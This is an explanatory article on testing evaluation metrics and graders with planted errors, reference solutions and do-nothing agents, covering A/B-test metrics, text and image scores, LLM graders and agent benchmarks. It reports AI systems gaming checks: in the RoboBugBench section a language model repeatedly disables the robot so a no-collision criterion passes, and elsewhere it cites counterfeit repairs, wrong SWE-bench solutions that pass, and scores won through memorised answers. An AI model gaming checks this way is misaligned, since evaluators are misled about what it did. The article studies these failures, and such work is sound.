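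Running the experiment for longer doesn't necessarily narrow the confidence interval for sessions per user. A longer experiment includes more users, which narrows the interval for most metrics, but the number of sessions also varies more from user to user. Kohavi and colleagues found that over 31 days this added variation almost exactly cancelled the benefit of the extra users, and they recommend including more users per day instead.

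A more sensitive metric may move in the wrong direction more often, and practitioners disagree about how much that matters. Suppose metric A moves significantly in 20 of 100 labelled experiments and is right every time, while metric B moves in 60 and is right in 45. B ranks higher on Dmitriev and Wu's main score, label agreement, by 0.45 to 0.20. They argue that disagreements with the labels usually have known causes and that an analyst can spot them using other metrics. Jeunen and Ustimenko (2024), in *Learning Metrics that Maximise Power for Accelerated A/B-Tests*, call a sign error "a capital sin", because people stop trusting the metric. If one wrong result cancels more than about 1.7 right ones, A is the better metric. B is reasonable where an analyst examines every experiment, but it would be risky as the only metric behind an automatic decision.

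Jeunen and Ustimenko tried to get both qualities by combining ten quick metrics into a weighted sum, with weights learned from 153 past experiments, 58 of which had known outcomes. An earlier method from the search company Yandex chooses the weights that give the largest average shift, measured in standard errors. This produced sign errors, because one enormous success can outweigh a failure. In their illustration, one metric shifts by 1.90 and 3.50 standard errors in two experiments, and another by −2.58 and 8.00. The second metric has a slightly higher average (2.71 against 2.70), so the method would prefer it even though it is significantly wrong in the first experiment. The paper prints the second average as 5.29, which comes from ignoring the minus sign.

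They then chose weights that minimise p-values, which barely fall when an already clear result becomes clearer. The new metrics showed no significant disagreement with the known outcomes. Used with ShareChat's main long-term metric and the best existing quick ones, they reached the same confidence as the long-term metric alone with as few as one-eighth of the observations. On their own, however, they missed about as many effects as the best existing quick metric. The evidence that they get an effect's direction right is also limited, since a metric with no sign errors in 58 experiments could still have a true error rate of about 5%.

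A more serious limit is that most of the known outcomes came from the long-term metric itself. If that metric were reversed, as queries per user was at Bing, the learned metrics would be reversed too and would still agree perfectly with the long-term metric. Jeunen and Ustimenko confirmed some outcomes by repeating experiments or following users for longer, but this doesn't help if the metric stays reversed. They also used experiments that intentionally made the product worse. These provide an independent check because the company knows the direction of the effect before it sees any metric.

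Microsoft's *STEDII Properties of a Good Metric*, a guide from its experimentation team, suggests using sessions per user as a guardrail (a metric that should not get worse) rather than as a measure of success, on the grounds that such metrics are hard to improve in a well-optimized product but fall very easily. The degradation experiment only partly supports this, because sessions per user took almost two weeks to fall significantly. An insensitive guardrail, like an insensitive non-inferiority trial, favours anyone hoping to find no harm, so a team should state the smallest fall its experiment could have detected.

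### Harming users to check a metric

Volunteers in a moxifloxacin trial agree to take a drug they don't need, but people who use a search engine rarely know which experiment they are in. In the degradation experiment, about 1.1 million of them got worse results for up to 47 days. Most probably wasted a few minutes, but some will have been looking for something important.

The harm can outlast the experiment. Kohavi and colleagues describe a 47-day experiment, possibly the same one, after which sessions per user took about three weeks to recover. In another case, a bug gave users a very bad experience, and their use of the search engine had not fully recovered after three months. Bing's system reused the same groups of users from one experiment to the next, so a group that had suffered from a bug could make the next change look harmful. The remedy was to reassign users at random for every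 experiment.

Song and colleagues justify their experiment on the grounds that search companies regularly change their ranking programs and some changes make results worse. If engineers know the early signs of damage, they can stop a bad change sooner. The experiment produced a program that predicted with 72% accuracy whether a frequent user would search in fewer sessions the following week. Predictions based only on past session counts were about as good as guessing, but adding click data improved them considerably.

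This is a reasonable argument for doing such an experiment once, but a weaker one for repeating it with every new metric. Labelled collections reduce the need to repeat it, because the company can test each new metric on harm that has already happened. Microsoft's guide recommends new experiments whose outcome is certain only for particularly important metrics.

A new degradation test can also be much smaller if it only has to check a sensitive metric. Queries per session moved by more than five standard errors on the first day, so a test with less than a third of the users would have had an 80% chance of detecting the shift that day. Checking sessions per user would still take weeks and a very large number of users. Teams that evaluate stored text or images can avoid the long wait and the need for so many users by damaging copies of the data.

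## Automatic quality scores tested on deliberately damaged output

Researchers can test a quality score by taking output known to be good, damaging a copy by a known amount and scoring both versions. The damaged copy should score worse, and more damage should make the score even worse.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, tested metrics for machine-written text by damaging text written by people and checking whether its scores fell. For translation, they scored one human translation against another as a baseline, then damaged the first and scored it again. A metric failed if it did not score the damaged version lower. When they could vary the amount of damage, for instance by cutting off more of the ending, the score also had to fall with each increase. They measured the damage by counting the insertions, deletions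 and substitutions that separate the two versions and dividing by the text's length.

### Errors that text scores missed

Most of the scores passed most of the tests. The table shows some exceptions, with one correct reaction for comparison.

| Score | Damage | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAUVE with GPT-2 (higher is better) | Ten random tokens at the start | 0.961 | 0.949 |
| MAUVE with GPT-2 | Ten random tokens at the end | 0.961 | 0.005 |
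| UniEval (higher is better) | Summary replaced by a claim to be a good summary | 0.864 | 0.905 |
| GPT-2 perplexity (lower is better) | Text replaced by a random string of common phrases | 25.6 | 4.5 |

MAUVE compares a collection of machine-written texts with a collection of human ones, using a language model's internal representation of the last token (a word or part of a word) in each text. When that model is GPT-2, the representation contains little about errors further back, because GPT-2 relies mainly on nearby words. When He and colleagues used RoBERTa instead, the same damage at the start cut the score from 0.969 to 0.037.

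Strictly speaking, MAUVE with GPT-2 passes even when the damage is at the start of the text, since its score falls from 0.961 to 0.949. He and colleagues still list this as a blind spot because such obvious damage should lower the score a lot. Setting a minimum drop in advance would have settled whether this result counts as a pass.

UniEval asks a language model yes-or-no questions, such as whether a summary is coherent, and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. Replacing real summaries with a sentence describing itself as coherent, consistent and relevant raised the UniEval score but lowered ROUGE-L, an older score based on the words shared with human summaries, from 0.286 to 0.126.

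Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, and low perplexity is supposed to indicate fluent writing. But random strings of common phrases had far lower perplexity than real paragraphs, because the end of a common phrase is easy to predict.

BERTScore matches the words of a summary with similar words in a human one. Its precision is the average match for words in the machine's summary, its recall is the average match for words in the human one, and the overall score is

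*F* = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Cutting off the end of a summary lowered recall but raised precision, and *F* did not fall. In an invented example where both start at 0.60, if truncation raises precision to 0.66 and lowers recall to 0.55, *F* is still 0.60. He et al. suspect that different summaries of the same article agree more at the beginning than at the end, so the words that remain match better. Every score passed the truncation test on one translation dataset, where the two human versions were almost identical, so passing on one kind of data doesn't show that a score would pass on another.

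A score that passes every damage test isn't necessarily the best one to use. BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a human translation, passed all the translation tests, but it agrees less well with human judgments than some newer scores that failed a few of them.

### How damage can improve an image score

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares generated images with real ones. An image-recognition network called Inception turns each image into a list of numbers, or features, and FID compares their averages and how they vary. With only one feature per image, the formula reduces to

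FID = (*μᵣ* − *μ₉*)² + (*σᵣ* − *σ₉*)²,

where *μᵣ* and *σᵣ* are the mean and standard deviation for the real images, and *μ₉* and *σ₉* are those for the generated ones.

A lower FID is better, so damaging the images should raise it. *Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2024) showed that FID is unreliable for images generated from text. According to *M3-Score* (2026), a paper on medical images, *Rethinking FID* found that FID can improve when images are distorted, miss gradual gains in quality and contradict human judges.

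The formula suggests one way this could happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the feature has a mean of 0 in both sets and a standard deviation of 10 in the real images and 8 in the generated ones, which vary too little. FID is then 4. Damage that adds random scatter with a standard deviation of 5 raises the generated images' standard deviation to 9.4, so FID falls to 0.3 and the damaged images score better. Scatter with a standard deviation of 12 raises FID to 19.6. A team that tried only the heavier damage would conclude that the score works.

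Jayasumana and colleagues also object that FID assumes the features follow a normal distribution. That assumption is needed for the claim in the survey *Text to Image Generation and Editing* (2025) that two distributions overlap completely when FID is zero. For example, if half the images had a feature value of −10 and half had +10, the mean would be 0 and the standard deviation 10. The FID between these values and a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would be zero, even though the two distributions have very different shapes.

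Their alternative, CMMD, compares how similar images are within each set with how similar they are across the sets, without assuming any particular distribution. It uses features from CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images. *M3-Score* reports that CMMD behaved consistently where FID did not.

Researchers have mostly reported newer scores alongside FID rather than dropping it. *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (2025), on faster image generation, reports FID with CMMD and ImageReward, a model trained on human preferences. *A Model-Internal Protocol for Assessing Multimodal Models as Integrated Systems* (2026) keeps FID only as an auxiliary score. FID is still the most frequently reported score for synthetic medical images, and *M3-Score* argues that CMMD is a poor substitute there because it relies on CLIP, which was trained on natural images.

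Damage tests also don't show whether a score improves when images get better. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* examined six datasets and found that FID can get worse as image quality improves, especially when the real images are very varied.

### False claims for a language-model grader

Evaluators now often ask a large language model to judge text output. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) used such a grader in a study of automatic code review. Kwon planted defects in eight files and ran each version of the review system three times on every file. A separate language model, without an answer key, graded each of the system's claims about the code as real, not real or unverifiable. For one version, the grader rejected none of 178 claims, which could mean either that the claims were very accurate or that the grader accepted almost anything.

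Kwon mixed 206 fabricated claims into the grader's input, and the grader rejected all of them. But many were easy to spot because they named things that didn't exist in the code. Kwon had designed the claims at three levels of difficulty, and the grader did equally well at each, so the test showed little about whether it would catch subtler errors.

The fabricated claims also helped reveal whether the grader had stopped early, because Kwon put them at the end of the list, where such a grader would miss them. A second grading task, on whether someone could check each claim's stated conditions within the file, lacked this safeguard. The model twice used up its output allowance before answering, and the software recorded an empty result without an error. The interim figure was 100%, but it fell to 85.4% once the missing answers were included.

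Kwon also tried Codex as a grader, and it rejected all 24 fabricated claims. But in six trials with human-verified claims, it called every claim unverifiable, so the test needed genuine claims as well as fabricated ones.

For a harder test, Kwon took genuine claims and changed each one just enough to make it false. Some altered claims put a defect in the wrong place, some described the correct code as faulty, and some gave a wrong quantity. Kwon had predicted that the grader would reject 40% to 75% of them, but it rejected all 12. It accepted 11 of 12 unaltered claims and called the other unverifiable, so it made no false rejections.

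Kwon had discarded an earlier version of this test because the labels gave away the answers. Altered claims had labels beginning with PC-M and genuine ones with PC-T. That version also put altered claims in the same list as their originals, so the grader could have compared the two instead of reading the code. The final version used meaningless labels and a shuffled order.

The labels on the easier fabricated claims contained the word "SEED", which could have hinted to the grader that the claims were fake, so Kwon compared results with and without those labels. The grader rejected 12 of 12 claims in each condition. It therefore didn't need the hint for claims this easy, but because both scores were perfect, the comparison couldn't show whether a hint would help with harder ones.

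### What 12 out of 12 can establish

A grader that misses one altered claim in five would still reject 12 out of 12 about 7% of the time. If *n* altered claims produce no misses, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Altered claims, all rejected | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The row for six matters because half of Kwon's 12 altered claims said the code was correct. The grader could have rejected those from the wording alone, since the task was to report defects. Only the other six required it to read the code. Kwon's rougher bounds of 25% and 50% come from the rule of three (3 divided by the number of trials), which is too cautious for such small samples. However, the 12 claims came from only four files, so they were not fully independent and the true uncertainty is larger than the table shows.

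By the same arithmetic, the false rejection rate could be as high as 22%. In the earlier notation, *d* could be as low as 0.78 and *f* as high as 0.22, so the grader might shrink a true difference between two systems by almost half.

The control strengthens the evidence that the review system's error rate is low. The grader rejected none of the 178 claims. If the claims were independent, its rejection rate would be below 1.7%, and the share of false claims would be below 3% even if the grader caught only 61% of them. But claims about the same file are related, and Kwon declines to treat any such figure as a bound on the true error rate. The control mainly makes it unlikely that the grader accepts nearly everything.

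### How the main result disappeared

Kwon had hoped to show that a second round of review finds more defects. Two rounds found the planted defect in 22 of 24 runs, compared with 14 of 24 for one round. A standard test that treats the runs as independent gives a p-value of 0.017.

The 24 runs were three repetitions on each of eight files, and repetitions on the same file usually gave the same result. Kwon therefore compared the versions file by file. The versions tied on three files, and the two-round version did better on the other five. If there were no real difference, the chance that all five would favour the same version would be 2/2⁵, or 0.0625. With only five files differing, more repetitions couldn't lower this p-value. Correcting for four comparisons raised it to 0.25.

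The second round also accounted for little of the gap. The two-round version found 20 of its 22 defects in the first round, while the one-round version found 14, even though the stored instructions for that round were identical. Six of the eight extra detections therefore came from variation between runs or from a difference in settings that Kwon didn't record.

With eight files, the study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the better version won on about 80% of files, so Kwon doesn't conclude that a second round is useless. A new study would need 12 to 25 files, depending on the true effect.

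The main result disappeared because of better statistics, although Kwon presents this as a case where a validated measure overturned its author's own result. The 12-out-of-12 control supports the error rate of the claims, but a keyword search, not the language-model grader, counted the detected defects. Kwon checked the keyword search separately by deriving new keywords from the differences between the defective and clean files, and none of the 72 verdicts changed.

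### Violations planted at known rates

Before scoring any model, Kurban and colleagues ran the test described earlier, in which their checks on claims about materials caught every planted violation at all three rates. They used this result to bound the error in the share of answers that they report as physically consistent. With *τ* as the true share of violations,

reported share − true share = *τ*(1 − *d*) − (1 − *τ*)*f*.

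Missed violations, *τ*(1 − *d*), make the models look more consistent than they are, and false alarms, (1 − *τ*)*f*, have the opposite effect. If the checks catch every violation (*d* = 1), they can't overstate consistency. In general, the error in the reported share is at most (1 − *d*) + *f*.

The claim that the reported share isn't too high can hold even if the checks miss some violations, because false alarms can offset the misses. The share of answers flagged equals *τ* × *d* / precision, where precision is the share of flags that are right. The checks therefore flag at least as many answers as they should whenever the detection rate *d* is at least as large as the precision. A more precise check raises fewer false alarms, so it needs better detection. For diffraction, where people confirmed 77.2% of the flags, the condition holds even if the checks miss a fifth of the real violations.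 For claims about whether a material is stable, where precision is 95.3%, it fails if they miss more than about 5%.

The guarantee also leaves the highest scores uncertain. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest reported consistency on diffraction, 82.0%. If the checks had the same false-alarm rate for its answers as for those in the audit, about 18%, they would have flagged about 18% of its answers even if all were consistent. Its true consistency could then be anywhere from 82% to 100%. The false-alarm rate may well differ between models, though, because most of the disputed flags were for values just outside the permitted range, and some models may produce more of these than others.

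### Are planted errors too easy?

Planted errors may be cruder than the ones models make naturally, and He and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic errors don't cover real ones well. This limitation weakens the evidence from a pass much more than the evidence from a failure. If adding ten random tokens to the start of a paragraph doesn't worsen its score, the score has a fault, even if no model would write those tokens. But a score that detects them might still miss a plausible wrong date.

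Natural errors can also be harder to catch because the grader is prone to the same ones. A model may write a plausible false statement and then accept it when grading. He et al. found a related bias in perplexity, where lower scores are better. The smallest GPT-2 model gave a perplexity of 21.1 to text from a generator built on itself and 24.4 to text from one built on the largest GPT-2. The largest model gave the same two generators 22.9 and 15.0, reversing their order. Kwon partly avoided this problem by using a grader from a different family than the models that wrote the reviews. A second model agreed with the grader on all 40 claims it rechecked, but two models can make the same mistake.

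Kwon changed genuine claims as little as possible, which is a good way to make planted errors subtler. But Kwon knew the purpose of the test when writing the changes, and lists a collection of naturally occurring errors as future work.

Kurban and colleagues have some evidence about natural errors. Their diffraction check accepts a claimed peak within 0.5° of a real one. When they applied a stricter limit of 0.1°, up to 36 of the 62 answers from a single model were wrong but had passed the check. The check was designed to catch only larger errors, and the planted violations were of that kind, so finding all of them gave no information about the smaller errors that models often make.

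They also tested a language-model grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on real model answers. They measured how often it rated a faulty answer as more suspect than a sound one, where guessing gives 50%. It scored 44.7% (interval 40.0% to 49.3%), and 73.5% in a separate comparison on microscopy. Because this was a small model from 2025 and programmatic checks decided which answers were faulty, the result is weak evidence about stronger graders. Still, these scores are far below the perfect scores on planted errors in both studies.

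Kurban and colleagues trained a small model on their checks' verdicts, and it scored 85.0% on familiar kinds of error. They then trained it on five kinds and tested it on the sixth. When the training and test data covered different materials, none of the six kinds was clearly above chance after correcting for multiple comparisons. The score for magnetism errors was 86.7% when answers about the same material appeared in both sets, and fell to 50.3% after they separated the materials. Success on one kind of error is therefore weak evidence about another, whether the errors are planted or natural.

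Kurban and colleagues' human review of flagged answers uses natural errors but measures only precision. To estimate how many natural errors the checks miss, people would also have to review answers that passed. If they read 100 randomly chosen diffraction answers that had passed and found no violations, the upper bound on violations among passed answers would be 3%, or about 1.5% of all answers. Confirmed violations make up about 38% of all answers, so the checks would be catching at least 96% of natural violations. This extra review would take about as much work as the team's review of 101 flagged diffraction answers.

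## Graders of AI agents tested with reference solutions and planted defects

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as running commands, editing files or changing records in a database. An agent may report that it has cancelled a booking when it hasn't, so most agent benchmarks use a program to inspect the result. Researchers can test that program by giving it work they already know to be right or wrong.

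Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, describe two ways a benchmark for AI agents can fail. In such a benchmark, an agent uses tools to work on a task in an environment, such as a copy of an airline's booking system. When the agent stops, a grader decides whether the outcome, such as a changed booking, counts as success. The first failure is a faulty task, which is either impossible or so easy to cheat on that an agent can complete it without the ability being tested. The second is a grader that misjudges the outcome. Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found faulty tasks in seven and faulty graders in seven.

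### A solution that must pass and an agent that must fail

The usual positive control is a reference solution, a worked answer that comes with the task. Running it in place of the agent is an oracle intervention, and the grader must mark the task as solved. This checks several parts of the evaluation at once. The reference solution will usually fail if a missing software package makes the task impossible or the answer key contains an error. Zhu and colleagues recommend that benchmarks include a reference solution that runs automatically.

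The matching negative control is an agent that does nothing, which the grader must fail. Zhu and colleagues tried this on τ-bench, where agents handle customer service for an airline or a shop while another language model simulates the customer. An agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o.

Some of these tasks are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer might ask to change a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. The database stays unchanged whether the agent correctly refuses or never looks at the ticket. A do-nothing agent can therefore test the grader only on tasks that require a change. On the other tasks, its score shows how much of an agent's success requires no ability, so benchmark developers should report that score beside the agents' scores.

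### Eight checks on a customer-service grader

Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, tested τ-bench's grader much more thoroughly. This grader checks that the agent's replies contain required text and compares the final database with the one that the reference solution would have produced. To make this comparison, it has to run the reference solution on the same database that it is grading.

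Five of Chen's checks are invariants, properties that a sound grader has whatever the task:

- Running the grader does not change the database.
- Running it twice gives the same verdict and leaves the same database.
- The verdict does not depend on the order in which it grades episodes (single attempts at a task).
- If the grader hits an error partway, it restores the database and reports the error.
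- After a session ends, the database still holds what the agent left there, and nobody has added actions to the record.

The other three are controls with known answers:

- An agent that does nothing must fail, and so must one that says the required text without making the required changes.
- The reference solution must pass.
- An accepted alternative spelling of the required text must pass.

To find out what these checks can detect, Chen planted seven classes of defect in the grader, in 21 variants. Each variant was tested on three targets: τ-bench's shop tasks, its airline tasks and a small set of artificial tasks. The resulting 63 combinations are not fully independent tests, because the shop and airline tasks share grading code. In 57 of them, a separate comparison showed that the defect changed the grader's behaviour.

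The table shows how these 57 were distributed and, for each class, which check caught defects that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

| Planted defect | Combinations | Indispensable check |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the database and never restores it | 9 | Do-nothing or talk-only agent |
| Restores the database only if no error occurs | 9 | Recovery from an error |
| Restores the database but not the record of actions | 9 | None, because several checks overlap |
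| Lets earlier episodes affect the verdict | 9 | Order of grading |
| Passes everything | 9 | Do-nothing or talk-only agent |
| Ignores the database | 7 | Do-nothing or talk-only agent |
| Rejects alternative spellings | 5 | Alternative spelling |

The checks detected 54 of the 57 combinations that the separate comparison had distinguished from a sound grader. They also detected two of the six that it had not, so those two probably did behave differently. In total, the checks detected 56 of the 63 combinations, and they raised no false alarm on a sound version of the grader.

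All three misses were the same variant, one on each target, in which the grader hides an internal error. The check on error recovery applies only when an error appears, and none did, so it recorded "not applicable" instead of a failure. A simple remedy would be to count "not applicable" as a failure whenever the tester has deliberately caused an error.

The reference solution failed under some of the planted defects, but another check always caught those too. It can't expose a grader that passes everything, because that grader also passes the reference solution. The overlap with other checks depends on the choice of defects. None of the seven classes is a grader that rejects everything, which is the fault a reference solution is best at exposing. Chen wrote all the variants, so 54 out of 57 is not an estimate of how many unknown defects the checks would catch.

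### The fault in the original grader

The first defect in the table came from τ-bench's own grader, which ran the reference solution to find the correct final database and then left that database in place. Chen had discovered the defect during an earlier study and planted a copy to confirm that the checks would catch it.

The grader's verdict was still correct because the grader had recorded the agent's database beforehand. τ-bench's own software uses this verdict and doesn't read the database again, so the fault doesn't affect it. But Chen's software graded each episode separately after the session had ended, when the database already contained the reference solution's work. As a result, an agent that said goodbye without doing anything received full marks for the database.

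The earlier study recorded a success rate of 94.3% over 4,320 episodes. Chen could not run the episodes again under identical conditions, so he replayed every recorded action on a clean database and graded the result. The number of episodes that passed the database test fell from 4,194 to 2,883, and the success rate fell to 65.5%. The replay looks reliable because it reproduced all 33,402 recorded tool responses exactly, as well as the grades of the 137 episodes that the fault could not have affected.

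The replay turned 1,244 successes into failures and no failures into successes. In the notation used earlier for imperfect graders, the faulty grading had *f* = 0, but it flagged only 247 of 1,491 failed episodes, so *d* was 0.17. It also flagged very different shares of each agent's failures:

| Agent | Recorded success | Corrected success | Share of failures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% | 9% |
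| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% | 6% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% | 30% |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the highest recorded score and the third-highest corrected one. Its recorded lead over Qwen3.7-Plus was 0.3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. After the correction, it trailed by 8.8 points (interval 2.0 to 15.6). The corrected data are not enough to show which of the top two agents is better, and they cover only 30 shop tasks.

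A reference solution would not have exposed this fault, because it should pass and would have passed whether or not the fault was present. Calling the grader once and checking its verdict would also have missed the fault, because that verdict was right. The do-nothing agent would have revealed it, but only if Chen had graded that agent with the same software and at the same moment as the real episodes. A simpler test, which needs no language model or answer key, is to grade a finished episode twice and compare the verdicts.

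These checks don't work on every benchmark. Chen tried them on a second benchmark, which creates the reference solution's final state only while its own software is running. An outside program could not reconstruct that state, so Chen had no valid positive control and reports no detection rate for it.

### A candidate list without the right answer

Chen planted defects in a grader, but researchers can also plant faults in the records of what agents did. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares methods for auditing such records, including how well they find the step where something went wrong. For this test, the researchers took recorded τ-bench runs in which the agent had copied an identifier from an earlier result, and replaced that identifier with a similar one from another run. Each method ranked the steps that could contain the fault and scored a point if it put the altered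 step first.

In the first version, the program built the list of candidates from the altered record. A step qualified if its identifier came from an earlier result. The altered identifier no longer did, so the program dropped the one step the methods were meant to find, and every method scored zero.

The test included six negative controls, simple rules that check only for side effects of the editing, such as an identifier in an odd format. They should score about the same as guessing, which finds the altered step about half the time because few steps qualify. All six scored zero, so the program reported that the planted faults were unsuitable. The faults were not the problem, but a team that trusted this report would have started repairing them.

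The oracle intervention showed that the error was in the program. The oracle uses the rule that defines the planted fault, so it looks for an identifier that appears nowhere earlier and should always find the right step, but it also scored zero. Low scores from the ordinary methods would not have proved that the program was at fault. In a related test of missing links between steps, some methods found the fault only 0.5% of the time even though the candidate list had no error. After Zhao and colleagues corrected the list, the oracle found the altered step in every run.

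They also found an error in how the program handled ties. If a method gave several steps the same score, the program counted only the first one listed as the method's choice, so the order of the list could raise or lower the method's own score. Zhao and colleagues now average over all possible orders. To keep the error from returning, they test the program with a method that gives every step the same score, which must do exactly as well as guessing.

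All six negative controls now score close to chance, but Zhao and colleagues still don't regard the planted faults as proven sound. They have shown for only three of the controls that the control detects an obvious side effect planted on purpose. The control for edit distance (how many characters the replacement changed) is not one of those three, and it scores furthest above chance.

### A robot that stood still

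A grader is especially hard to build when success depends on how the software behaves. *RoboBugBench* (Tuzikov, 2026) tests whether language models can repair 33 real defects in software that steers robots. The benchmark compiles each proposed repair and runs the robot in a simulation. The original software has very few tests that capture such behaviour, so Tuzikov had to write the success criteria and then check whether they worked.

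Ten of an early set of 15 defects had a single criterion, that the robot must not collide with anything. A robot that doesn't move meets it. Tuzikov predicted that repairs that prevented the crash without fixing the defect would pass, then wrote some and confirmed it. With one of them, the robot travelled 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres. A language model also used this strategy, unprompted, in five out of five runs. The benchmark now includes criteria that the defective software already meets, and a second mission in which the robot has to behave normally, so a repair that disables the robot fails.

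More seriously, a review found that the check meant to validate the criteria was mathematically unable to fail. To take an invented example, a check that a success rate lies between 0% and 100% will pass whatever the data. Because such a check passes every positive control, a tester can expose it only by giving it something that should fail.

After a software change, every recording of the robots' measurements contained only zeros for about a day while the robots drove normally, and no one noticed. Two automatic checks passed during this time because they read the program's logs, not the measurements. The software now checks that the measurements vary before using them.

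Tuzikov then compared the grader's verdicts with independent labels. At first the grader rejected 43.8% of correct repairs because of a defect in the grader itself. After recalibration, it wrongly rejected one of six correct repairs and still wrongly accepted two of eight bad ones. If these fractions are accurate, *d* − *f* rose from about 0.31 to 0.58, and a comparison of two models would need less than a third as many repairs. But one rejection in six is compatible with a true rate from 0.4% to 64%, so the figures alone are weak evidence that the grader improved.

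In a later test with 11 of the 33 defects, Tuzikov wrote five new correct repairs that differed from the reference solutions, and the grader accepted all of them. It also accepted all 11 of his counterfeits, which hid the symptom without repairing the defect. Testing only the correct repairs would not have revealed this failure.

The grader had accepted a repair if each run fell within the range seen with the reference solution. When Tuzikov instead compared whole distributions of measurements, the grader rejected four of the 11 counterfeits and none of the five correct repairs. A looser threshold caught seven counterfeits but rejected one correct repair. Better statistics can't catch every counterfeit. In one defect, setting a parameter to zero makes the program divide by zero. The reference solution corrects the value. The counterfeit reports success, but it stores the new value where nothing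 reads it and keeps using the old one. The difference doesn't show in the robot's recorded movements, so the grader would need access to the program's internal settings to detect it.

Because the simulation varies from run to run, a reference solution can fail by chance. A repair must pass all three runs, so a correct repair that passes 90% of single runs passes the benchmark only 73% of the time (0.9³). Running the reference solution many times would measure how often correct repairs fail for each defect.

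### When the reference solution passes but other correct answers fail

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies long used to compare their models. Each problem comes from a real bug report in one of 12 open-source projects, and the reference solution is the change the project's developers made to fix it. The grader runs two groups of tests. One group fails on the original code and passes after the developers' change, and the other passes both before and after it. Because the benchmark is built this way, the reference solution passes and an agent that changes nothing fails.

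Running the reference solution is still useful, since the operating system or programming language version alone could make some tests in the original SWE-bench fail. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page about how Epoch uses the benchmark, lists 484 problems that Epoch has validated on its infrastructure and leaves out the other 16.

But the tests may accept the developers' change and reject other correct ones. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of these problems. The faults fell into three groups:

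- In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details of the developers' solution that the description didn't mention. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that gives the function another name crashes before the tests can run.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered work that the description didn't ask for. In one case, the developers had fixed three faults in a mathematical function together. The description covers one of them, but the tests check all three.
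- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

OpenAI chose problems that a strong model had trouble with, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500. If none of these were solvable from the description, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. The 362 problems that OpenAI didn't audit may include more faulty ones, but o3 solved them consistently, so their tests accept at least one answer that a model can produce.

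A model can still pass a faulty problem if it has memorized the developers' solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning included the fact that the project had added it in about that version. On such problems, the score partly measures whether a model has seen the answer. Running the reference solution can't reveal this, because the reference solution is the answer the model may have seen.

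The tests also accept wrong solutions. Zhu and colleagues cite a study in which agents passed 5.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified without a correct solution, and Tuzikov cites another in which 77% of the problems had at least one wrong solution that would pass. The second figure is much higher, probably because it includes problems where a wrong solution would pass even if no agent had submitted one.

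### Controls with more than one correct answer

A reference solution shows that the grader accepts one correct answer. To learn whether it accepts others, a team has to submit others.

The easiest way to check that a grader accepts other correct solutions is to rewrite the reference solution without changing what it does. A program can rename functions that the description doesn't name, or split one function into two, and the result should still pass. This would have exposed the tests that import `get_annotation`, but not the tests that cover three faults, because a rewritten reference solution still fixes all three.

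To estimate how often a grader rejects correct solutions, someone has to write solutions from the task description without seeing the tests or the developers' change. Reviewers must then decide whether each solution is correct without relying on the tests. Tuzikov's five new repairs were a control of this kind, although he knew the criteria when he wrote them. All five were accepted, but by the formula used earlier for altered claims, the false rejection rate could still be as high as 45%. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 correct solutions, all accepted.

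Those 59 solutions should come from as many problems as possible. SWE-bench Verified has separate tests for each problem, so an alternative solution to one provides little evidence about the tests for another. τ-bench, by contrast, grades all its tasks with the same function, so a few alternative answers can reveal a fault that affects every task.

Answers also vary in ways unrelated to correctness. In another part of CatchBench, a language model read agents' configurations and named the capabilities that each agent didn't need. The grading program required each name to match the configuration exactly. Five of the 1,187 replies contained a name that didn't match, in some cases because the name in the configuration had an extra space, and the program treated those replies as naming nothing. One of these configurations had 337 unneeded capabilities, so the model received 337 misses for a mismatched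 name. The model scored 0.659, about the same as the 0.654 of a simple set of rules. When Zhao and colleagues left out the five replies, the model's score rose to 0.695, clearly ahead of the rules. An oracle that supplied the answer key would have scored perfectly even with this grader, because the key spells every name exactly as the configuration does.

When a team lacks the resources to produce new solutions, it can review answers the grader has rejected, starting with problems that strong models repeatedly fail. OpenAI found 82 faulty problems this way by examining little more than a quarter of the benchmark. This method finds faults efficiently, but it can't show how often the grader rejects correct answers overall. That requires a random sample of correct answers, including ones the grader accepted.

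## Known-effective interventions in tests of model internals

Claims about what happens inside a model are harder to check than a grader's decisions, which people can review by reading the answers it rejected. A model computes thousands of numbers for each word, and nobody can tell what they mean by looking at them. Researchers therefore test these claims by changing the numbers and watching what the model does, and these experiments need positive controls too.

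A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it has a list of numbers, called the activation, for every token. A direction is a list of the same length that researchers can add to the activation or remove from it. Researchers usually claim that a particular direction represents a concept, such as French or refusing a request.

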